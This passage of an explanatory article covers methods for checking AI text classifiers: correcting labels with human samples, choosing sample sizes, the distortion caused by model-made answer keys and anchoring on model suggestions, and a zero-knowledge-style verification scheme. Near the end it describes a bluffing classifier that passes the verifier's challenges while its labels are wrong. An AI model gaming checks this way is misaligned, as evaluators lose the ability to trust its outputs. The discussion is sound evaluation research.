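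Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such weights to correct the label of each item:

adjusted label = classifier's label + (person's label − classifier's label) / chance of selection

Items that nobody read keep the classifier's label. Suppose a message had a 1 in 48 chance of being selected for reading, and the people who read it reject the classifier's "medical" label, which is coded as 1. Its adjusted label is 1 − 48 = −47. That value is meaningless for a single message, but it offsets similar errors among the messages that nobody read, so averages over the collection come out right. Researchers can then use the adjusted labels in later analysis, for example to test whether medical questions are more common at night.

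### How many labels to collect

For a simple random sample, the number of labels depends on the error rate and the margin the evaluator can accept:

number of labels = error rate × (1 − error rate) × (1.96 / margin)²

Measuring an error rate of 14% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 510 labels, or a little over four hours' work at half a minute per label. Measuring it to within one point takes about 4,600 labels. The size of the collection makes almost no difference once it is much larger than the sample, so 510 labels give nearly the same precision for 4.5 million conversations as for 50,000.

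Estimates for a single category need more labelled messages. If 20% of messages are medical, a random sample of 200 contains about 40 medical ones, and if the classifier finds 28 of them, its sensitivity could be from about 56% to 84%. If 2% were medical, the sample would contain about four. Oversampling the messages that the classifier marked as medical would improve the estimate of how many of those marks are correct, but the medical messages it missed are among the unmarked ones, and finding enough of them takes a lot of reading. When labels are contested, each item also needs at least two readers so that the evaluator can tell mistakes from reasonable disagreement.

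### Keeping the human labels independent

Using another model's labels as the answer key would be cheaper, but even a small error rate in the key can badly distort the results. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 medical scans, 10% of which showed a disease. The simulated language model used to label the scans found every case but wrongly marked 10% of the healthy scans as diseased, which added 900 false cases to the 1,000 real ones. A perfect diagnostic program would find only the real cases, so measured against this key it would appear to miss nearly half, a sensitivity of 53%.

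People who see the model's labels first can produce labels with a similar problem. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines, using a scheme with 20 labels. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw a model's suggestions, which they could reject.

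GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Llama 3.1 70B's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how often they adopted them.

The suggestions also changed the findings. People labelling without help assigned 4 quotes to "basing decisions on data", making it one of the rarest reasons for getting vaccinated. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions assigned it 19. They worked no faster, but they felt more confident and agreed with one another more, so these usual signs of good labelling would not have revealed the problem.

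The task was subjective and the unaided crowdworkers often disagreed, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements. An evaluator couldn't tell this from the higher score, because it would rise whether people adopted good suggestions or bad ones. The safest procedure is to collect the human labels before showing anyone the classifier's output. If people later review the disagreements, the evaluator should keep both sets of labels.

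### Trust without any labels

De Wynter proposes a way to decide whether to trust a classifier when nobody has labelled any items. The No-Data Algorithm, which de Wynter (2025) introduced in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret without revealing it. It requires a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine the label. For the chatbot messages, these could be whether the user wants advice, whether it concerns health and whether the patient is a person. For each message:

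1. The classifier produces a similar message, which should meet the same criteria, and a label.
2. A verifier, which can be another prompted model, chooses one of two challenges at random. One is to show that the two messages get the same list of answers to the criteria. The other is to show that each relevant part of the original has a counterpart in the new message that meets the same criteria.
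3. If the classifier passes, the process repeats for a set number of rounds. If it fails, the process stops, and the algorithm reverses the label with a probability chosen in advance.

The classifier's success rate is the share of messages on which it passes every round, and de Wynter treats it as the main measure of trust. In the proof, a bluffing classifier passes r rounds with probability (1/4)^r, or about 1.6% for three rounds. This assumes that a bluffer cannot prepare for both challenges. If it could always prepare for one of them, it would pass each round half the time and all three rounds 12.5% of the time, so the proof must also assume that its preparation often fails.

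The more important assumptions are that the rubric is right and that the verifier applies it correctly. Suppose the rubric's only criterion is whether the user wants help with a health problem. The classifier can then match the message about Bella with one about a limping cat, pass both challenges every time and still be wrong. A criterion about whether the patient is a person would expose the error, but only if someone thinks to add it and the verifier applies it correctly.

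A high success rate doesn't imply accurate labels either. In an experiment on binary strings, a decision tree passed the challenges for every item in the task it had learned, but only 62% of its labels were correct. On an unfamiliar task it passed for only 5% of items, so the success rate did show which task it had learned.

De Wynter also tested the method on chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. GPT-4.1 acted as both classifier and verifier. With the rubric for the task, its success rate was about 87% and its labels were 76% accurate, but with a rubric for a different task, its success rate fell to about 1% and its accuracy was close to chance. De Wynter had used replies labelled by native speakers to choose GPT-4.1's prompts for the first task, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works without any labels.
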